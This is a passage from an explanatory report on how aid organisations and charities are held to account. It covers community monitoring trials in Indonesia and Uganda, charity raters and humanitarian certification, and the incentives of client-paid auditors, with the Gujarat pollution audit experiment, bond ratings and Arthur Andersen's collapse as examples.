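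The audits may also have discouraged villagers from keeping watch themselves. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, reanalysed Olken's experiment and found that invitations and comment forms had a large effect in villages that expected no audit and no effect in villages that expected one. If they are right, Olken's averages understate what villagers can do when nobody else is checking.

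### Ugandan clinics

The most encouraging evidence that people can hold the services they use to account comes from Uganda. *Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) tested community monitoring of government clinics there. Local NGOs told residents how their clinic was performing and held two rounds of village meetings, where residents planned what to do about it and met the staff. A year later, residents were monitoring their clinics more closely and health workers seemed to be trying harder. More people used the clinics, fewer young children died, and children weighed more.

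Björkman Nyqvist and Svensson report that the gains lasted. Four years after the programme began, the risk of a child dying before the age of five was 23% lower in participating communities. *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring* (Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson, 2017) also reports that a cheaper version, with meetings but no information about staff performance, had no effect on care or health. *The power of information in community monitoring* (2015), a briefing from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in such trials, reports that communities without the information mostly raised problems that only the authorities or NGOs could solve, while those with it raised problems they could influence themselves, such as absent staff and long waits.

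*Information Improves Provider Behaviour* (Donato and Garcia Mosqueira, 2018) reanalysed the original experiment and confirmed that health workers' behaviour and clinic use had changed. Those findings are safer to rely on than the exact size of the health gains.

In *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) studied a programme, run ten years later, that copied the first one as closely as possible. Their trial covered 187 health centres in 16 districts and followed 7,288 households. Conditions were still poor before the programme began, when researchers making unannounced visits found only 29% of staff at work.

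Residents and health workers received a report card that compared their centre with the district average. About 100 people attended a typical community meeting, and some of them then agreed a joint plan with the staff. Facilitators returned every six months to check progress.

After 20 months, the quality of care and patients' satisfaction had each improved by between 0.07 and 0.08 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely results normally vary. Researchers conventionally regard even 0.2 as a weak effect. Centres in the programme were about six percentage points less likely to have run out of important drugs, which matters because staff in the country often stole drugs to sell. But residents did not monitor or press the staff any more than before or use the centres more, and no fewer children died.

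One possible reason is that the programme reached too few people, since under a fifth of households in the participating villages had heard of the meetings. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the meetings in the earlier, successful trial involved only about 6% of households.

Raffler and colleagues put more weight on changes in Uganda itself. Deaths before the age of five fell from 117 per 1,000 children in 2004 to 59 in 2014, and the easiest improvements may already have been made. Their own programme did reduce child deaths in the areas where the death rate had been highest. They also compared similar health trials in other countries. Five trials, including the two in Uganda, measured whether citizens put more pressure on staff, and only the 2004 trial found that they did.

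The small improvement in care seems to have come from the health workers themselves, perhaps because the report card embarrassed or motivated them. The improvement was nearly twice as large where local government officials had attended the meetings. Unlike residents, these officials could discipline staff. But they chose which meetings to attend, so the places they visited may have differed in other ways.

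### When pressure from below can work

To hold an aid organisation to account, people need to see the failure and tell who caused it. An Indonesian labourer knew whether he had been paid, but a Ugandan mother who left a clinic without medicine could not tell whether the nurse had sold it or the government had never sent it. The nurse could always blame the government. Much of an INGO's work falls between these cases. Villagers can see that a pump has broken, but not whether the INGO bought a bad one or the district failed to maintain it.

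Information helps people hold an organisation to account when they can act on it and when it reaches them without going through those they are supposed to be watching. An INGO might paint the size of the ration on the warehouse wall in the local language, so that a dishonest storekeeper can't hide it from the families who collect it. An annual report in English would do very little for them.

Accountability also requires someone who can impose a penalty. Grossman and Michelitch (2018) studied a Ugandan organisation that scored district politicians on how well they did their jobs and sent the scores of a randomly chosen group to their constituents. The politicians in that group did better only where they faced real competition for their seats, and even there public services did not improve.

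The people an INGO serves don't elect its country director, so any penalty has to come from headquarters, a donor, a regulator or an office such as BRAC's ombudsperson. A complaint must reach one of them without passing through the person it concerns. Even this may not be enough if headquarters keeps the details from donors, as Oxfam GB did over Haiti.

INGOs are probably harder to pressure than the clinics were. Villagers who complain about a government clinic can usually expect it to be there next year. An INGO can move to an easier district, and people who know this may put up with an unreliable pump rather than complain and risk having none.

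## Who rates and certifies international NGOs, and who checks the raters?

Most people who give to an INGO will never see its work or meet the people it helps. Several organisations offer to check the work for them. Some publish ratings for donors, while others audit INGOs against a standard or comment on the reports INGOs write about themselves. These organisations differ a good deal in how closely they examine INGOs and in who pays them.

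### Ratings for donors

Charity Navigator, the largest American rater, gives charities between zero and four stars. Its *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 242,627 rated charities. Charity Navigator rates only charities based in the United States, which excludes Oxfam GB, but many of the charities it rates work abroad.

Charity Navigator bases its star ratings on a score out of 100, and a charity needs at least 90 for the maximum of four stars. According to its *Giving with Confidence* (2026), the system introduced in spring 2026 uses 49 measures in four groups. One group covers accountability and finance, including whether most board members are independent and whether the charity has a whistleblower policy. The other groups cover impact, leadership and planning, and culture and pay. Nearly all the data come from the charities themselves, through either an online portal or Form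 990, a tax return they must make public.

Charity Navigator examines finances far more often than results. By June 2025 it had scored 242,179 charities on accountability and finance but only 9,784, or 4% of those it rated, on impact. This is largely because it spent only about $8.2 million that year, or roughly $34 per rated charity, which wouldn't pay for much of an accountant's time or for a field visit.

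Charity Navigator charges neither the charities it rates nor the people who look up their ratings. Individual donors supplied 68% of its revenue and foundations another 19%. Not charging charities spares it a conflict of interest, but donors can use the ratings without contributing, so it has little money for such a large job.

Charity Navigator is trying to learn more about results. Its *Spring 2026 Rating Methodology Update* (2026) describes a pilot, initially open to 500 participants, in which a charity calculates what it spends per outcome and labels each figure a guess, an estimate or a direct measurement. Staff review the report and may suggest improvements, but the charity still supplies the figures. Charity Navigator also now scores what charities write about their use of feedback, where it once gave credit simply for taking part. This is a better test, though an INGO with a good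 writer at headquarters may score well regardless of how its field offices use feedback.

In *Impact ranking database*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities doubts that anyone should rate impact on this scale. It warns that even a low error rate could leave Charity Navigator with more complaints than it could handle. An error rate of 1% would mean more than 2,400 wrong ratings. Rethink Priorities suggests a short list of highly effective charities instead.

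GiveWell, another American non-profit, already publishes such a list. Its researchers study a few programmes in depth, such as the distribution of bed nets against malaria, and estimate how much good each does per dollar. GiveWell relies on donors and charges the charities nothing. It publishes its calculations, and in 2022 offered prizes to outsiders who found important faults in them. GiveWell examines results much more closely than Charity Navigator can, but it helps only with the few charities on its list. A donor who wants to know whether a particular INGO runs its refugee camps well will probably find nothing there.

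The BBB Wise Giving Alliance grew out of the Better Business Bureau's work on charities in the 1920s. Its *2024 BBB WGA Annual Report* (2026) describes about 1,500 reports in which its analysts judge national charities against 20 standards. The process starts with a questionnaire that charities fill in voluntarily. A charity that meets every standard becomes "accredited", although in auditing terms this is closer to certification. The Alliance is revising its standards and planned to release a draft for comment in early 2026.

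The BBB Wise Giving Alliance evaluates charities for free, but an accredited charity can pay to display its seal, with a fee that depends on the charity's size. Because only accredited charities can buy the seal, the Alliance has a mild financial reason to accredit more of them. Charging every applicant the same fee, whatever the result, would remove that incentive but would also put off poorer charities.

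### How a charity with low overhead can do less good

Charity Navigator's financial measures include the share of spending that goes to programmes. The rest, which pays for administration and fundraising, is usually called overhead. Donors like the programme share because it is easy to compare and seems to show how much of their money reaches the people served.

Suppose two INGOs each spend $1 million on village pumps that cost $10,000 to install. Thrifty Wells keeps its overhead to $100,000 and installs 90 pumps. It has hardly any purchasing staff, so it buys poor parts, and half the pumps have failed after three years. Careful Wells spends $250,000 on overhead, partly to employ experienced buyers who send bad parts back. It installs only 75 pumps, but 80% still work after three years.

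| | Thrifty Wells | Careful Wells |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Overhead | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Share spent on programmes | 90% | 75% |
| Pumps installed | 90 | 75 |
| Pumps working after three years | 45 | 60 |
| Total cost per working pump | $22,222 | $16,667 |

A donor who chose by the share spent on programmes would pick Thrifty Wells and get 15 fewer working pumps. Charity Navigator's threshold used to be 85%, which Thrifty Wells would have met and Careful Wells would have missed. Charity Navigator has since lowered it to 70%, on the grounds that a higher share does not always lead to more impact. Both charities would now pass, so donors couldn't use the threshold to choose between them.

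High overhead is not a good sign in itself. Careful Wells could have spent the same $250,000 on an expensive office and had no more working pumps than its rival. Somebody has to visit the sites and count the working pumps to find out whether the overhead was useful.

### How charities report their costs

The share also depends on how a charity labels its spending. Accountants have to divide every expense, including salaries, between programmes, administration and fundraising. Charity Navigator gives the example of an employee who earns $50,000 and spends 60% of her time on programmes and 40% on fundraising, so $30,000 counts as programme spending. An outsider can't easily tell whether the true figure was 60% or 30%. If Careful Wells relabelled $100,000 of its overhead as programme spending, it would reach the old 85% threshold without repairing any more pumps.

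Some charities misstate these costs. Ranjani Krishnan, Michelle Yetman and Robert Yetman studied the problem in *Expense Misreporting in Nonprofit Organizations* (2006). In Poets&Quants' *Thought Leadership at UC Davis Graduate School of Management* (2024), Michelle Yetman recalls that they were following up a report that half of non-profits claimed to have no fundraising expenses. They found that some of these organisations were raising money on the internet. Claims of zero were more common where donations or managers' pay were sensitive to the reported ratios, so at least some of the errors probably served the interests of the organisations or their managers.

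An older survey described by CFO, a magazine for finance executives, found that 37% of non-profits that raised at least $50,000 reported no fundraising costs, as did nearly a fifth of those that raised more than $5 million. A reported zero doesn't prove dishonesty, because a small charity may lack a trained accountant, and some charities receive their money from a related organisation that does the fundraising and files its own tax return.

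In a recent dispute, two raters disagreed about how much a charity spent on its programmes because of one accounting decision. OUR Rescue, an American charity that works against human trafficking, had four stars and a score of 96 from Charity Navigator. CharityWatch's *Gaming the System?* (2026) found that the charity had left more than $4.8 million of legal costs out of the statement that divides its spending by purpose. Using the charity's own figures, Charity Navigator had calculated that 69.7% of its spending went to programmes. CharityWatch, a smaller rival whose analysts read accounts by hand, added the legal costs back and got 62%.

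OUR Rescue replied that the costs came from "extraordinary litigation matters" unrelated to its mission or operations. CharityWatch thought this explanation made things worse, because donors might ask why a charity had used their money to pay those costs. It sent further questions in early March 2026 and had received no answers when it published its article later that month.

CharityWatch has an interest in this dispute because it competes with Charity Navigator for attention and donations, and its article ends with an appeal for money. But anyone can repeat its arithmetic from the charity's public filings. Charity Navigator points out that charities prepare Form 990 from audited accounts and that an executive signs it under oath, which should deter crude fraud. Neither safeguard helped here, because the charity's audited accounts left the legal costs out of the same breakdown.

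### Do donors follow the stars?

A poor rating can penalise a charity only if donors act on it. *Charity Watchdogs and the Limits of Information-Based Regulation* (Prakash and Szper, 2011) studied 90 non-profits in Washington state and found that changes in their Charity Navigator ratings made little difference to donations. The non-profits' staff thought donors relied more on familiarity and word of mouth.

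Yörük (2016) used data on 5,400 charities to compare those just above and just below the cut-offs between star ratings. On the current scale, for example, a charity that scores 90 gets four stars and one that scores 89 gets three, although they are probably about equally good. If the first then raises noticeably more money, the extra star is the most likely reason. Yörük found that an extra star usually had a minor effect, often too small to distinguish from chance. But for small charities with less than $8.5 million in assets and fairly low fundraising expenses, it raised contributions by nearly 20%, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Better Ratings Help Small Charities but Not Big Ones* (2016).

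Both studies can be right. Donors learn little from the stars of a charity they have known since childhood, such as Save the Children, but a star rating may be the only outside opinion available on a charity that nobody knows. Prakash and Szper's sample was also small, and donations go up and down for many reasons, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. In The Conversation's *Charities can get a 6% donations boost*, the researcher Jennifer Mayo reports such an effect from her study of roughly 9,000 charities between 2002 and 2019. Donations rose by about 6% when a charity gained its third or fourth star, but there was no such increase when it went from one star to two.

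Another explanation is that many donors never look at the ratings. Brown, Meer and Williams (2017), in *Social Distance and Quality Ratings in Charity Choice*, ran an experiment in which people earned money and could give some of it to one of ten charities. Showing ratings beside the charities' names influenced which one people picked. People seem willing to use a rating they are shown, even if they wouldn't have searched for it.

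Pela (2024) found in *The effect of peer ratings on nonprofit contributions* that a charity's donations tended to be lower when its competitors had better ratings, so one charity may gain donations at another's expense. Ratings are working as intended if donors are moving money from worse charities to better ones, but that requires the ratings to be accurate.

A Charity Navigator executive told The NonProfit Times' *Episode 47* that about 80% of the money people give through its website goes to charities with three or four stars. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because nearly half of the charities in Mayo's data had four stars, and people who donate through a rating website are presumably those who care most about ratings.

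Because stars are valuable, charities also have a reason to adjust their figures to reach the cut-offs. In the same podcast episode, a Charity Navigator vice president discussed Mayo's evidence of "bunching", where an unusual number of charities land just above a cut-off. Bunching can make a method like Yörük's less reliable, because charities that crossed the line by relabelling their costs may differ from those just below it in ways that also affect donations.

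Losing a star, then, is probably not much of a threat to a famous INGO. Much of its money may come from governments anyway, and their officials have started to rely on a different kind of check.

### Certification against the Core Humanitarian Standard

A certificate is useful to a government official because an auditor has examined the organisation against a published standard. *Trust but verify?* (Prakash and Gugerty, 2010) treats voluntary programmes of this sort as a way to impose obligations on non-profits that outsiders can't easily monitor. For aid agencies, the main example is the Core Humanitarian Standard. The current edition, *The Core Humanitarian Standard on Quality and Accountability* (2024), sets out nine commitments to people affected by crises and is meant to address the imbalance of power between them and the organisations that help them.

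CHS Alliance, a network of aid organisations, runs the verification scheme and requires its members to take part. Members can assess themselves, ask for independent verification, or seek certification, a formal finding that they meet the standard. The Humanitarian Quality Assurance Initiative (HQAI), a non-profit, carries out the independent audits. Its auditors examine how an organisation works from its head office to the field, so they may notice problems that a tax return would not show, such as an unstaffed complaints desk.

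HQAI uses a client-pays model, in which the organisation being audited chooses and pays the auditor. According to CHS Alliance's *Overcoming the Cost Barrier*, a subsidy fund managed by an independent committee can cover up to 90% of the cost. HQAI now calls it the Facilitation Fund and gives priority to national organisations with low incomes, especially those facing their first audit. Large INGOs can therefore expect to pay for their own audits.

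HQAI's clients pay it, which gives it a reason to be lenient, and research on auditors in other industries suggests that such incentives matter. *Intermediary Report* (Meur, Morais and Fer, 2024) describes HQAI as the only accredited body that audited against the standard, with 70 organisations using its services. This reduces the risk of leniency, because an INGO that disliked HQAI's findings could not switch to a more lenient accredited auditor. It could still give up certification and return to assessing itself, so HQAI has some reason to keep its clients satisfied.

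HQAI describes accreditation as the "certification of the certifying body" and says that a government agency is usually responsible for it. HQAI gained accreditation in December 2018 under ISO/IEC 17065, an international standard for certifiers, and must renew it every year. The accreditor examines whether HQAI is competent and impartial and whether it responds to complaints. It might discover that HQAI had sent an untrained auditor to a refugee camp, but it would not normally visit the camp to check a trained auditor's conclusions.

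Donors have begun to replace some of their own checks with these audits. In February 2025, Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, which replaced DFID, introduced a shorter due diligence process for certified organisations (FCDO, 2025). Auditors who vet partners for the European Commission's humanitarian department may also rely on HQAI's work for relevant questions (*Table CHS External Recognition*, 2024). The UN's humanitarian office plans to pilot the use of HQAI audits in place of its own capacity assessments.

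These arrangements save INGOs a lot of duplicated paperwork, which reduces the cost of accountability that worries Wenar. They also make certification more valuable to an INGO, so the threat of losing it is more serious. The drawback is that several donors may now miss the same thing, and if they all rely on one audit, they have no other account to check it against. Over Haiti, DFID and the Charity Commission at least had different accounts from Oxfam GB to compare.

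It is less clear that certification improves aid. CHS Alliance and HQAI's *Intermediary Impact Study* (2024) used self-assessments by 104 organisations and 89 audit reports from 43 others that had chosen certification or independent verification, all from 2016 to 2023. Such records can show whether an organisation's scores improve between audits, but not whether they would have improved anyway, because organisations choose their own form of verification and the most motivated may choose the strictest. An HQAI auditor, HQAI's quality assurance officer and an independent statistician wrote the fuller report, so HQAI was partly assessing its own usefulness.

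### Accountable Now's review panel

Accountable Now is a network of civil society organisations, including INGOs, that pay membership fees and commit to reporting on their own accountability. Its *Accountability Reports* explains that an Independent Review Panel reads every report and replies with a letter noting strengths and suggesting improvements. The panel includes experts in human rights, business and safeguarding, according to the network's *Launching 20 Reflections From 20 Years*. Accountable Now has seven full-time staff, up from three in 2022.

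The process is closer to peer review than to an audit. An INGO's managers may be more willing to discuss a weakness with experienced colleagues than with a donor who could stop paying. A good letter might lead an INGO to fix a complaints system that few people use.

But the panel works mainly from what the INGO has written. It would have had no obvious reason to doubt Oxfam GB's assurance about beneficiaries in Haiti, for example. The panel's letter also carries no penalty unless someone else acts on it, such as a donor who asks what the INGO has done about the criticisms.

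### Where the checking stops

Any of these checkers could be careless or biased, so each needs a checker of its own, which needs checking too. The table shows who checks each of these checkers.

| Checker | Who pays it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Charity Navigator | Mostly individual donors and foundations | Rival raters and journalists; regulators and courts if it breaks the law |
| BBB Wise Giving Alliance | Charities that license its seal, among others | Much the same |
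| GiveWell | Donors | Anyone with the patience to go through its published calculations |
| HQAI | The organisations it audits, with subsidies for some | An accreditor, every year |
| Accountable Now | Its members, among others | Its members and anyone who reads the panel's letters |

HQAI has the most orderly chain of oversight. An accreditor checks HQAI's procedures, other accreditors check the accreditor's procedures, and accreditors that are government agencies also answer to ministers. But each reviewer is further from the aid work than the one before, and none of them repeats the audit. Outsiders occasionally review the whole scheme, as in HERE's *CHS Verification Scheme Review*, but a donor can't learn from even a thorough review of the scheme whether a particular certificate was deserved.

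Charity Navigator has no accreditor, and its most serious check in 2026 was a lawsuit. Alaska's attorney general filed it in March against Charity Navigator, GoFundMe, PayPal and three other companies. The state accuses them of creating donation pages for charities without the charities' consent (Alaska Department of Law, *Attorney General Stephen Cox Sues FinTech Companies for Impersonating Alaska Nonprofits' Identities*, 2026). The case grew out of questions from reporters in California, according to Brooks in *Alaska accuses crowdfunding websites of violating law*.

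Charity Navigator publishes alerts about charities in trouble, and to its credit it put one on its own page, telling donors to "proceed with caution". In August it settled the case through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept, and updated the alert to report the settlement.

The case concerned how Charity Navigator collected donations, not whether its star ratings were accurate. A rater that overrates a charity in good faith usually breaks no law, so regulators and courts have no reason to step in. Journalists and rival raters such as CharityWatch are left to find the mistake. Charity Navigator also relies on others to find problems at charities, and its alerts often cite news reports or government investigations.

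In practice, the chain of checks ends at an accreditor, a regulator, a court or the press. These bodies also make mistakes. Checking stops there partly because nobody will pay for another layer, and partly because these bodies have powers or independence that the raters lack. A court can compel people to hand over documents, and a newspaper gets its money from readers and advertisers, so it doesn't depend on a fee that an INGO could cut off.

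They can also examine very few cases. *Charitable Oversight* (Atkins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that includes American charity regulators, describes challenges to the authority of state officials at a time when the number of non-profits is growing. Reporters have even less time for routine checks and mostly depend on tips, which took more than six years to arrive in Oxfam GB's case.

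## Does payment by the audited party change what an auditor reports?

Like HQAI, most auditors of companies and factories take their fees from the organisations they audit. An auditor that writes a lenient report to avoid losing one client may lose all its clients if somebody finds out.

### The auditor's break-even point

Suppose a factory hires an auditor to measure the pollution in its waste water, and the auditor finds too much. If the auditor reports this, the factory will hire somebody else next year, and the auditor will lose the $10,000 a year in profit it had expected from the factory for another three years, or $30,000 in total. If the auditor reports clean water instead and the regulator finds out, the auditor will lose its licence and $200,000 in future profit from all its clients, including the factory.

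An auditor who cares only about money will compare the $30,000 with the chance of getting caught multiplied by $200,000. The two are equal when the chance is 15%, which is the break-even point:

break-even chance = gain from leniency ÷ loss if caught

If the real chance is only 5%, leniency costs the auditor $10,000 on average and saves it $30,000, so leniency pays.

Higher fees alone would not help. If fees rose enough to double the auditor's profits, the auditor would have twice as much to lose both from being caught and from annoying the factory, so the break-even point would stay at 15%.

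Random assignment works better. If the regulator chooses the auditor and the factory can't dismiss it, the auditor loses no business by reporting strictly, so the $30,000 no longer counts. But the factory can still offer a bribe. A $12,000 bribe gives a break-even point of 6%, so leniency would still be barely profitable.

A generous fixed fee now helps, because the auditor's profits no longer depend on pleasing the factory. With $400,000 to lose, the auditor would break even at a 3% chance of getting caught, and would refuse the bribe. Re-checks, in which someone else repeats a sample of the measurements, raise the real chance of getting caught without changing the break-even point.

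| Arrangement | Gain from leniency | Loss if caught | Break-even chance | Real chance | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays | $30,000 | $200,000 | 15% | 5% | Yes |
| The same, with profits doubled | $60,000 | $400,000 | 15% | 5% | Yes |
| Random assignment, with a bribe | $12,000 | $200,000 | 6% | 5% | Yes, barely |
| Random assignment and a generous fixed fee, with the same bribe | $12,000 | $400,000 | 3% | 5% | No |
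| The same, with re-checks | $12,000 | $400,000 | 3% | 20% | No |

In the last row, the factory would have to offer more than $80,000 to change the auditor's mind.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested all of these changes together in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire an auditor every year. The rules included safeguards. An auditor could not keep the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of any auditor that filed false reports.

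Factories paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees ($800). So some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Half carried on as before. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random in 2009 and 2010 and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, from 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

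Because the colleges re-check 20% of readings, an auditor who falsifies ten has about an 89% chance of having at least one re-checked. A single mismatch proves little because pollution varies from day to day, but that variation much less easily explains a long run of mismatches that all favour the factory.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some of the factories that had chosen their own auditors, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the limit for particulates (dust and soot from boiler chimneys), but the colleges found 59% above it.

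The table gives the share of particulate readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) and the share of readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit.

| | Factory chose the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Particulates just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulates just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
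| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

Auditors chosen by the factories seem to have invented readings that were low enough to satisfy the regulator but not suspiciously low. They did this even for some very clean factories, probably because making up an unremarkable number was cheaper than measuring the real one. The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

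In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked for factories in both groups. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported compliance about 18 percentage points less often at the factories they had assigned to it, so the change can't be explained by better auditors joining the scheme. The result also bears on an argument from psychology, which they cite, that auditors deeply involved with a client can't be impartial even if they try. The auditors in Gujarat became far more accurate when accuracy was in their financial interest, whatever they felt about their clients.

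About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories with assigned auditors than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

This fits how the regulator behaved. It threatened to close factories or cut off their electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Factories only slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. The size of the fall in pollution is uncertain because a few extremely dirty factories among those that chose their own auditors account for much of it. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks the estimate by almost half.

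Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. The experiment also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the colleges' staff might have got to know the auditors they were checking and started colluding with them.

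Gujarat's regulator was convinced enough to require random assignment of auditors from 2015 (J-PAL, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*). The regulator also fixed the fee in advance (3ie, *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*). In August 2025, India's government issued national rules that also assign auditors at random (Vision IAS, *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, 2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear lines of authority and a lack of transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility.

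### Bond ratings before and after 1974

A company that issues a bond borrows money from investors, and a rating agency grades how likely the company is to repay. The agencies first charged investors for these grades. Moody's began charging the companies instead in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. This arrangement, called issuer-pays, is the bond market's version of client-pays. A common explanation for the switch is that cheap photocopying let investors share ratings without paying for them, much as donors can use Charity Navigator's star ratings for free.

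Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A stronger economy can't explain the rise, because it should have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds as well.

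The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which was enough to reduce the interest on a bond by about a tenth of a percentage point, or $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees and for bonds of lower credit quality. Jiang and colleagues treat both as signs of a conflict of interest, where S&P had a stronger reason to please the issuer.

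However, a higher rating may be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that an agency under contract to an issuer can learn more from it, including information investors don't have. It finds that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, compared with agencies paid by investors. On this view, S&P's ratings were too low before 1974 because it had too little information.

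Both effects could have been present. Better information would explain the improved predictions, but it less naturally explains why ratings rose only where S&P had more to gain, unless those issuers also shared the most information. The Gujarat experiment is easier to interpret because the colleges could measure the same chimney a few days after the auditor did. Nobody can directly measure a company's chance of default, and most companies with a mediocre rating repay their debts anyway.

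Duflo and colleagues also cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of a credit rating agency's ratings for collateralised debt obligations, the bundles of loans that became notorious in the 2008 financial crisis. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these products more accurately than the more commercially minded team that rated them, so the agency apparently had the knowledge to rate them more accurately. The gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades.

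Charging investors for ratings would not remove every bias. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulations require some investors to hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings, so these investors may want a risky, high-yielding bond to have a good rating even if it is inaccurate.

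### When reputation outweighs the fee

*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) argues that large auditors have good reason to be honest, because an auditor caught cheating for one client may lose its other clients, and a large auditor has more of them. If the auditor in the example above had $20 million to lose instead of $200,000, its break-even point would fall from 15% to 0.15%.

Evidence on company auditors gives this argument some support. When an auditor has substantial doubt that a company will survive another year, it must issue a public warning, called a "going-concern" opinion, which may prompt the client to find another auditor. In *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) examined whether auditors issued fewer of these warnings to companies that also paid them for other services, such as consulting. They found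 no significant link between the warnings and fees for other services, audit fees or total fees. They suggest that auditors worried more about lawsuits and damage to their reputation than about losing a fee.

A fee that hardly matters to a global accounting firm may matter a great deal to one of its offices. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) examined local offices of the Big Five, then the largest accounting firms. Measured by clients' sales, each firm's largest client made up less than 0.2% of its audit business, but the average client made up about 8% of its local office's business. If dependence on fees caused leniency, the offices should have been more lenient with their most important clients.

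Reynolds and Francis found the opposite. Among 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, those that were more important to their auditor's local office were more likely to receive a going-concern warning. Auditors also seemed to allow important clients less freedom over accruals, the accounting estimates that managers can use to flatter their profits. Francis sent the paper to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, in September 2000, when it was considering banning auditors from consulting for their audit clients. His professorship was named after KPMG, one of the five firms, which is a possible conflict of interest but doesn't make the result wrong.

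Auditors may be most careful with going-concern opinions, because if a company collapses a few months after a clean report, the missing warning is obvious and investors may sue. An inflated estimate of a subsidiary's value may go unnoticed for years. Results also differ between countries. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that Australian auditors who earned more from other services were less likely to issue going-concern warnings to struggling clients. These auditors may have been lenient, or they may have learned things from their other work that gave them good reason to be less worried.

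Audits of American companies appear fairly reliable overall. *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) reports that serious misstatements have been relatively rare since 2007, below the 5% that auditors commonly treat as an acceptable risk. They also seem to be getting rarer. But these figures count only the errors that came to light, and auditors who missed a problem are usually reluctant to look for it again.

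Auditors often escape a penalty even when a client's false accounts are discovered. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) examined 533 cases of misreporting and found that the SEC had charged the auditor in 93 (17%). Many of the other auditors may have done nothing wrong, since a determined client can deceive a careful auditor. Still, a lenient auditor faces SEC action only if someone discovers the false accounts and the SEC then blames the auditor, though private lawsuits add to the risk.

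### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the Big Five accounting firms when its client Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had used partnerships to hide debts and inflate its profits. A few weeks before the bankruptcy, it cut nearly $600 million from the profits it had reported since 1997. Andersen had approved the original accounts. In 2000 Enron had paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work.

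By DeAngelo's argument, Andersen should have audited Enron strictly. Enron supplied only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion a year. On the break-even calculation for the whole firm, Andersen should have given up Enron rather than accept even a 1% chance of ruin. But the Houston partners who handled the account depended on Enron much more heavily than the firm did. They stood to lose their most important client, while partners around the world would share the losses from a scandal.

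Andersen's collapse shows that a valuable reputation does not always keep an auditor honest or careful, and that the punishment DeAngelo described can be severe. Many clients left, and the firm stopped auditing public companies in August 2002. Many of the tens of thousands of employees who had never worked on Enron's accounts lost their jobs.

The Enron case doesn't show that the fees caused the bad audit. Enron's managers worked hard to mislead people, and Andersen's staff might have misjudged the complicated transactions even for a smaller fee. We also can't infer from one case how often auditors give in to their clients. The studies of going-concern opinions are better evidence of that.

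A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002 of obstructing justice, not of approving false accounts, after its staff had shredded documents about Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then the firm had almost ceased to operate. Congress had meanwhile restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their audit clients and created a board to oversee auditors, but companies still paid their own auditors.

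### Evaluators under pressure

Organisations that commission evaluations of aid and other social programmes often see a draft before anyone else does, and can ask for changes. Wenar suspected that aid consultants produce favourable reports to get more work. Morris and Clark (2013), in *You Want Me to Do WHAT?*, studied evaluators more generally through an anonymous survey of a random sample of more than 2,500 members of the American Evaluation Association, of whom 37% replied.

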